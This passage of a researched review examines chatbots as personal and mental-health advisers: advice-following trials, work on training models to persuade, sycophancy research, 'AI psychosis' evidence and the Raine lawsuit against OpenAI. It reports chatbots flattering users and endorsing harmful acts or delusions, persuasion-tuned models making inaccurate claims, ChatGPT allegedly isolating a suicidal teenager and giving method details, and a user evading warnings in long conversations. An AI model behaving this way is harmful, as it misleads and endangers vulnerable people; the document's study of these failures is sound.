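Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had gone and both groups' scores were roughly back to their starting levels. Advice from a chatbot with access to personal information led to slightly better scores than advice from one without it, but no better than a chat about hobbies.

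People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who did not. But the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes in their lives may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better, whatever the chatbot suggested.

Averages can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety symptoms had clearly worsened or had crossed the threshold clinicians use for screening. This happened to about 6 to 8% of people in each condition, and the rates were very similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

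Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether people with no other help are better off discussing a problem with a chatbot than with nobody. It also tested a single conversation in a general sample. The researchers chose not to recruit people in crisis and did not study the months of intensive use that have caused most concern.

### A larger sample and newer models

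The 2025 results came from one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers have partly addressed this by enlarging the trial, which now covers three models and nearly three times as many people, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the version released in August 2026.

| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
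| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 75–79% across conditions |
| Followed advice in a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice on very severe problems | 62% | 64% |
| Potentially harmful replies before filtering | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| People who would have seen one | 22 (0.96%) | 73 (1.13%) |

The main result held up, and the gap between the groups widened to at least 19 points. The pattern in well-being was the same for all three models. People were slightly less likely to follow advice on more important problems, but more than 60% still did. There had been signs of this decline in the earlier data. The share of potentially harmful replies more than tripled, while the share of people who would have seen one hardly changed. The increase is not good evidence that newer models give worse advice, because these replies may have clustered in fewer conversations or the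 researchers may have counted them differently.

### Training a model to persuade

The UK researchers told GPT-4o to help people rather than persuade them. Many of the same institute's staff had already studied the effects of chatbots meant to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no such conversation.

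One technique used a second model to choose the chatbot's replies. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, along with how far each person's opinion had moved. They trained the second model on this data to predict which reply would be most persuasive at a given point in a conversation. Then, each time a new participant wrote a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one the second model scored highest.

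Having a second model choose among drafts added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. With this technique, one model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The technique leaves the original model unchanged, so a company that uses a model through developer access could add it.

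Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the second model chose the replies, the share of accurate claims from the open-source models fell by 2.2 points. A simpler method, telling the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence, was more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade (10.6 points against 8.3), but could reduce accuracy further. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, and a user who cannot check every claim may be impressed by how many there are.

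A chatbot's persuasiveness can also change without anyone outside the company knowing why. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's later training in ways it did not disclose. An update could therefore change how strongly a chatbot influences patients after a clinician has judged it suitable for them.

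We can only infer whether any of this applies to therapy. The political chatbots argued for a position chosen in advance, to people who had not asked for help and had little to lose. Someone in distress usually brings the problem themselves, may return every night, and may want comfort more than facts. These differences could make the person easier or harder to influence, and we can't tell which from the political experiments. A company could train a second model to pick the replies that make users follow advice or stay longer, but how well that would work on people seeking mental-health support is unknown.

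Training methods do not even carry over reliably from one political experiment to another. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive writing increased its effect on readers' opinions, but further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. In the British experiments, imitation had brought no significant gain, while selecting the better reply had helped. Some of the difference may be because the Americans read fixed texts, whereas the British participants could respond.

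How much a chatbot changes people's opinions on a questionnaire is a poor guide to whether they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive AI conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

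### Convincing advisers and unchanged donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that separates trust from persuasion more clearly than the advice trial could. Participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and said how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

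Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. But those who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. These differences were not statistically significant. The comparison between AI advice and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6, so the AI could have reduced giving by as much as £10 or increased it by about £1. The experiment found no persuasive effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

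The conversations may explain why the advice had so little effect. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants and named a sum, it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It adapted to the people it advised, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who are told their plan is sensible may find the adviser very convincing and still do what they already intended.

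This result does not contradict the UK trial. Participants in that trial came with a problem and wanted suggestions, while the lottery players faced a simple choice that many already had a view on. The donation experiment shows that high ratings for trust and quality are not enough to show that advice influenced people. It also included a group who faced the same decision without advice, which the UK trial lacked.

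A chatbot's instructions also matter. Maier's model was told to give advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was explicitly told to raise donations by explaining what each gift would achieve. It competed with a professional canvassing firm, and its advantage over human persuaders extended to real donations. The unchanged donations in Maier's experiment therefore don't guarantee that a chatbot with a particular goal would have no effect on people's behaviour.

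People may also remain open to influence from an unreliable adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants reasoning questions with definite answers and had a model argue for one answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. When they never learned the answer, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Personal decisions are closer to the second situation, because people who decide to confront their mother or stop seeing a friend don't learn minutes later whether they chose correctly.

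### Five days of advice

It is hard to judge people's habits from one conversation. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot retained nothing between sessions. In another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

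Personalisation made no difference to most of what the researchers measured, including how close people felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it and whether they regretted what they had shared. After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory of the chatbot that had one was empty on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may be the reason instead.

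This doesn't fit well with the UK trial, where personal information made people more likely to follow advice, by four points. The effect in the political experiments was in the same direction but even smaller, at less than half a point. Together, these results give little support to the idea that a chatbot gains great power over people simply by knowing a lot about them.

Repeated use had more consistent effects. Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, felt closer to it and thought it more competent. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of these changes may be due to growing familiarity with the study or the order of the topics. Still, a trial with one 20-minute conversation could underestimate the influence of a chatbot that someone consults every day.

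The study also addressed the professional bodies' worry that chatbots will displace human help. By the end, people whose chatbot had a memory, and those whose chatbot had no personal information, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than at the start. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile remained as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot that recalls past conversations feels more like a person and so replaces one more easily. That would not explain the decline among people whose chatbot had no personal information.

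## Chatbots that agree too much: the Stanford experiments

The UK advice trial measured whether people did what a chatbot suggested. A chatbot can also do harm by assuring people that what they already believe or intend is right. This behavior, called sycophancy, is the basis of the American Psychological Association's complaint that chatbots validate users where a clinician would challenge them.

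### How ratings produce agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from the stage of training in which raters choose between replies. No company can pay people to judge every reply, so developers train a second program, called a preference model, to predict what raters would choose, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic.

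Training can considerably amplify a slight preference among raters for agreeable replies. In the standard mathematical model of the process, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by the odds that raters prefer it, raised to a power. The power is higher when the developer lets the chatbot move further from its starting behaviour. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, or odds of 55 to 45 (1.22). With a power of 10, the odds of agreement rise about 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that initially agreed half the time would agree 88% of the time after training.

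Real ratings are less uniform than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three large collections of ratings and finds that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and raters often favoured agreement most strongly where it was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore also penalise appropriate agreement. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more sycophantic, it is often unclear whether the cause is the preference model, the method of adjusting the chatbot to it, or both.

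A change in training can quickly make a chatbot more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* it said its changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A click records how someone feels about a reply at that moment, which may change within a week.

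### Eleven models against human judgement

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false factual claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study published in *Science* in March, examined whether models affirm the user's actions and self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

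The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven models that anyone can download. Of these prompts, 3,027 were open-ended requests for advice and 6,560 were statements describing harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The other 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster. They used another language model, which they had checked against human raters, to identify replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The endorsement rate is the percentage of those replies that endorsed it.

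On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time. Reddit readers had judged all of the Reddit posters to be wrong, but the models sided with 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The study's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans, appears to be an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit readers' rate of zero.

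One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins, while GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Flattery is often less obvious. According to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to justify them in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and a model attributed this to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

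The rates exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% means it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements. That is still a lot of endorsements for forgery and deceit. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so counting only explicit endorsements may also miss some harm.

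### What agreement did to 2,405 people

The team then ran three experiments on how agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

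The table gives the difference between the two groups, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Effect of agreement | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying stated source (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
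| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make changes. They were also 13% more willing to use the model again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

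These effects are large for such a short exchange, but they are differences between people who talked to agreeable chatbots and people who talked to critical ones. No group received a neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from critical chatbots making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The researchers also recorded people's intentions immediately after the exchange and did not follow up on what they did.

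The experiments cast doubt on two of the remedies in the American Psychological Association's advisory, which asks developers to disclose that a product is AI and to make it less human-like. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A machine-like tone made no difference to that influence either. In one experiment, participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. According to Stanford Report, participants rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective, so they are unlikely to notice when to be wary.

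### Two cases where agreement makes an illness worse

Most people come to little harm from being slightly too sure of themselves after a quarrel, but reassurance or agreement worsens some patients' illness.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder, an intrusive thought causes anxiety, and the person does something to relieve it, such as asking for reassurance. A man who fears he left the stove on asks whether he would have smelled gas, hears that he probably would have, and feels better for ten minutes. Because asking brought relief, he learns to ask again when the doubt returns. A therapist would help him resist asking and find out that the anxiety fades on its own. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a similar pattern in a colleague's patient, who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question 20 times a day. A friend would soon notice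 the repetition. Because each answer is reasonable, with sensible advice on when to call a doctor, a test that scores replies one at a time would miss the problem.

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. Suppose a woman is convinced that her colleagues are sending her coded warnings in their emails. A clinician would ask what she has noticed, how sure she is, what else might explain it, and what she would expect to see if she were wrong. A sycophantic chatbot may call the pattern striking and offer to decode more emails. She then seems to have new evidence and an ally. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its earlier agreement makes later agreement more likely.

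Elaine Shen and colleagues tested how ChatGPT handles such beliefs in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in March 2026. Clinicians rated its replies to psychotic and ordinary prompts without knowing which of three versions had produced them. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts. GPT-5 did better than the free product. According to the JAMA Network release, people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, so those who most need the safer version may be least able to pay for it.

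### What the reports of "AI psychosis" show

Since 2025, news reports have described people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. The media call this "AI psychosis," which is not a diagnosis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said the evidence was mostly anecdotal, in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) republished that August.

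*You're Not Crazy* is a case report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional during immersive chatbot use. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. Three months after treatment, she stopped her antipsychotic medication, resumed the stimulants, kept using chatbots, and became psychotic again. Any of these could have contributed, and a single case can't separate their effects. Caldwell and Ho (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Machine madness* with a patient who also had substance-induced psychosis.

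Conversation records show more directly what chatbots do. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the analysis started with delusional users, it cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Simulated conversations allow fairer comparisons between models because each can receive the same script. Dr Au Yeung, whose team built one such test, psychosis-bench, told JMIR that bigger models are not necessarily less sycophantic. But simulations involve no real users, so they measure how a model behaves and not how it affects people.

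Some psychologists in the American Psychological Association's survey reported delusions among patients who used chatbots, but the survey counted psychologists, not patients. The best estimate of how often this happens comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched patient records for words such as "ChatGPT". *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes how three of them read the notes of patients with psychosis and classified the chatbot's role. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives the results published in October. Of 215,712 people who had received mental-health care since December 2022, 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it, so AI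 can feature in a delusion without a chatbot reinforcing it.

The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to that model's known sycophancy. Chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were also growing over the same period, and both would have increased the count too.

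### Amplifying an illness or causing one

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, and two others propose that clinicians replace the single label "AI psychosis" with four roles a chatbot can play. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he explains that a chatbot can be a catalyst, setting off psychosis in someone with no history of it, or an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that leads to risky action. In 2021, for instance, a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. The chatbot can also be the object of the delusion, as when a user believes it has supernatural powers. A person in this last group may well develop schizophrenia even if they lose access to the chatbot.

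Most clinicians quoted in this debate think that chatbots mainly amplify delusions. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not see one, and he considers cases in which the chatbot is a catalyst very rare. At Vanderbilt, where clinicians had noticed a rise in AI-related delusions, researchers judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 64% of the 28 cases and the object of the delusion in 21%, which leaves at most four in which it could have been a catalyst. Sarma adds that heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers that one of his patients with bipolar disorder takes when becoming manic.

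The opposing view is that chatbots can cause harm that would not otherwise have occurred. The case of the 26-year-old woman and the finding that 61% of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode both fit this view. But a first episode often follows months of growing suspicion and confusion, so a chatbot can amplify symptoms already present in someone who has no diagnosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says such people are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them, and a chatbot will readily supply one. The Stanford experiments show that agreement can shift the judgement of ordinary adults, but becoming more certain about a quarrel is very different from becoming psychotic.

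The two views are closer than they sound. Torous notes that people in the reported cases often stayed up all night and withdrew from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If that person would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot has caused harm, even though the vulnerability was already there. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to follow people at high risk from before their symptoms began and record when heavy chatbot use started. Sarma's group is collecting patients' conversation logs to compare with their medical histories, which may at least help establish the order of events.

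The American Psychological Association put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks in the headline of its September 2026 magazine article, but the article's summary says psychologists are addressing "AI-induced psychological harm", which implies that AI is the cause. For psychosis, the evidence so far better supports Sarma's term, "AI-associated".

### Attempts to make models agree less

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more exact change to training. Developers would prevent the model from siding with users more often than it did before training on ratings, while keeping it as close as possible to the model they would otherwise have produced. Cheng's team found that a simple instruction to begin its answer with "wait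 a minute" also made a model more critical.

Newer models have shown some improvement, but the evidence is limited. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others used to giving advice to rate replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-5's replies seemed slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o's, but they scored worse on everything else, including warmth and likely effectiveness. Many users had publicly asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. The study excluded posts from people in acute distress, and companies have since released newer models. In the donation experiment described earlier, ChatGPT-5.5 still affirmed people's plans almost twice as often as human advisers did, although there was nothing wrong with most plans to give money to charity.

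### When disagreement drives people away

A chatbot that contradicts everything would also fail people. If the woman who sees coded warnings in her emails is told only that her belief is false and she should see a psychiatrist, she may close the app or decide that it is part of the plot. Participants in the Stanford experiments, who were not ill, were less willing to return to the critical adviser. Some researchers also see possible benefits in a friendly chatbot for people with psychosis. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a proposal that a predictable, unthreatening companion could draw someone's attention away from hostile voices.

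Clinicians avoid both errors by validating the feeling without endorsing the belief. They can tell the woman that it must be frightening to feel watched at work, and then ask what else might explain the emails. Sheffield recommends starting from the patient's experience in this way so that patients rely on clinicians and family, rather than AI, to make sense of what is happening. The Stanford data weakly support trying this with chatbots. In the experiment that varied tone, agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm, which suggests that a warm critic loses less trust than a cold one. The result was barely statistically significant, and it came from people imagining someone else's quarrel.

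## The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

Sycophancy is also central to the best-known lawsuit alleging that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no jury has heard the evidence.

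### What the family alleges

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, gives the fullest version of their case. It alleges that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his anxiety, two recent bereavements and thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT allegedly affirmed his darkest thoughts and presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see. The complaint also alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him detailed information about ways to end his life, and that it urged him not to leave a sign that might have led his family to step in.

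The lawyers chose these passages from thousands of chats. OpenAI has publicly objected that the passages need more context, not that ChatGPT never wrote them.

The family also says that OpenAI's software detected the danger. Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Some of the difference in mentions is to be expected, because a chatbot writes longer messages than its user and has to mention suicide when it refers someone to a suicide hotline. The 377 flagged messages are more important, because flagging protects users only if it leads to some action. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family argued in its original complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations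 about self-harm in the same way.

The amended complaint adds that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules. The company's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before the release of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, OpenAI introduced guidelines that required it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) notes that the 2024 and 2025 rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, calls these instructions contradictory.

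A chatbot can stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm, as clinicians do, and a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But clinicians also bring in other people when the danger is high. The family therefore has a stronger case against OpenAI for what it failed to put in place of the refusal than for removing the refusal.

The complaint also says that Raine's use grew after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. The timing doesn't show that the new rules were responsible, because he may have written more as his distress grew. His total use also rose roughly tenfold, so a tenfold rise in the *number* of self-harm messages could reflect more chatting overall. Ostrovsky instead describes a tenfold rise in the *share* of conversations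 about self-harm, which would be a much bigger change in what he was discussing.

The family's legal claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Unlike negligence, strict liability can apply to a defective product even if its maker took care. The amended complaint also accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Ostrovsky explains that the family must then prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them. The Raines also want the court to order safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

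### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dated back several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that, in his last weeks, he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

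Suicide seldom has a single cause, and California law does not require one. A jury would decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Raine's death. Evidence that he was already at risk would help OpenAI but would not settle the case, because a product can make things worse for someone already vulnerable. The family would have to connect ChatGPT's replies to his death, however terrible those replies were.

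Both sides may be describing the chats accurately, since the same transcripts could contain a hundred referrals to help and every reply the family quotes. A count of referrals doesn't show when they came or what else ChatGPT wrote in the same message, so the full transcripts would help a jury much more. OpenAI submitted them under seal, so the public could not read them, and said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it did this because they were sensitive. In a December update to that statement, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

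OpenAI also blames misuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that its filing cites terms of use that prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The company also claims that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder. But product law generally expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI had been training its models to respond to suicidal users since early 2023. A jury might blame the safeguards more than Raine if a 16-year-old could get past them by giving a different reason for his questions.

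### Where the cases stand

The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the Raines' case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a single judge took charge. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination means the courts don't have to decide the same technical disputes 12 times, and it reduces the risk of conflicting rulings, but a family that sued early may have to wait for the other cases.

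Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a hearing on 24 July that the group had grown to about two dozen suits and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last for years. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that four more private suits, filed on 14 October, are likely to join the group.

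On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, as Florida had done in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. This allegation can apply to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to be licensed, unlike the American Psychological Association's complaint to the FTC, which was about false claims to hold a licence.

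The suits against Character.AI came before the Raines' suit and have mostly ended without a verdict. The Florida case, filed in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old boy, also named Google and Character.AI's two founders as defendants. In 2025 a federal judge let most of its claims proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the boy's mother and several other families. A settlement doesn't establish whether the product was defective, so the Raines can't rely on it as precedent.

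### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

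OpenAI did not explain the mechanism further, but a likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. At the start, a mention of suicide stands out and closely resembles the examples used in safety training. After several hundred messages, the conversation has its own tone, private jokes and habits of agreement, and may look very little like those examples. Outside researchers have since tested whole conversations for this kind of decline.

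OpenAI also said in the statement that its filter sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies it should have blocked. The company said it would adjust the thresholds. It added that human reviewers examined cases in which a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. This is defensible because a police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis, but it meant that suicidal users generally had to call for help themselves.

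### How OpenAI arrived at 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people. The Australian Psychological Society and others have published this calculation. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may be in both groups.

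OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations, which clinicians reviewed, and using software to count conversations whose text matched. Nobody interviewed or diagnosed the users, or asked whether they had a plan. Some may have been testing the chatbot or writing fiction, while others in serious danger may have typed nothing that the software recognised.

OpenAI warned that when something is so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. If only 0.10% of users were really planning or intending suicide, and the software caught four-fifths of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else, it would still flag 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. About 560,000 of those would be false alarms, and the software would miss another 160,000 people who were in danger. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to check how close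 this example is to the truth.

Others have repeated the figure with less caution. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that about 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent", omitting the word "potential". Multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear in more than one week. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since people already in distress may turn to it for help. But even if the true number is half as large, ChatGPT is talking to more people at possible risk of suicide than any clinic could see, and even rare failures will affect many of them.

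### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has announced changes to the model, the app around it and who the company alerts. The percentages below come from OpenAI's own tests.

| Announced | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reminders to take breaks; GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model | Over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies |
| September 2025 | Some sensitive conversations go to slower "reasoning" models; parents can link accounts, set limits and receive alerts if a teenager seems to be in acute distress | None given for people in crisis |
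| October 2025 | Further training of GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians; wider access to hotlines | About 65% fewer replies on suicide and self-harm that fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| February 2026 | Plans for adults to name a trusted contact who can receive an alert | None given |
| May 2026 | Short "safety summaries" carry warning signs from one conversation to the next | Safe replies in suicide and self-harm tests up 50% in long conversations and 39% across separate ones |

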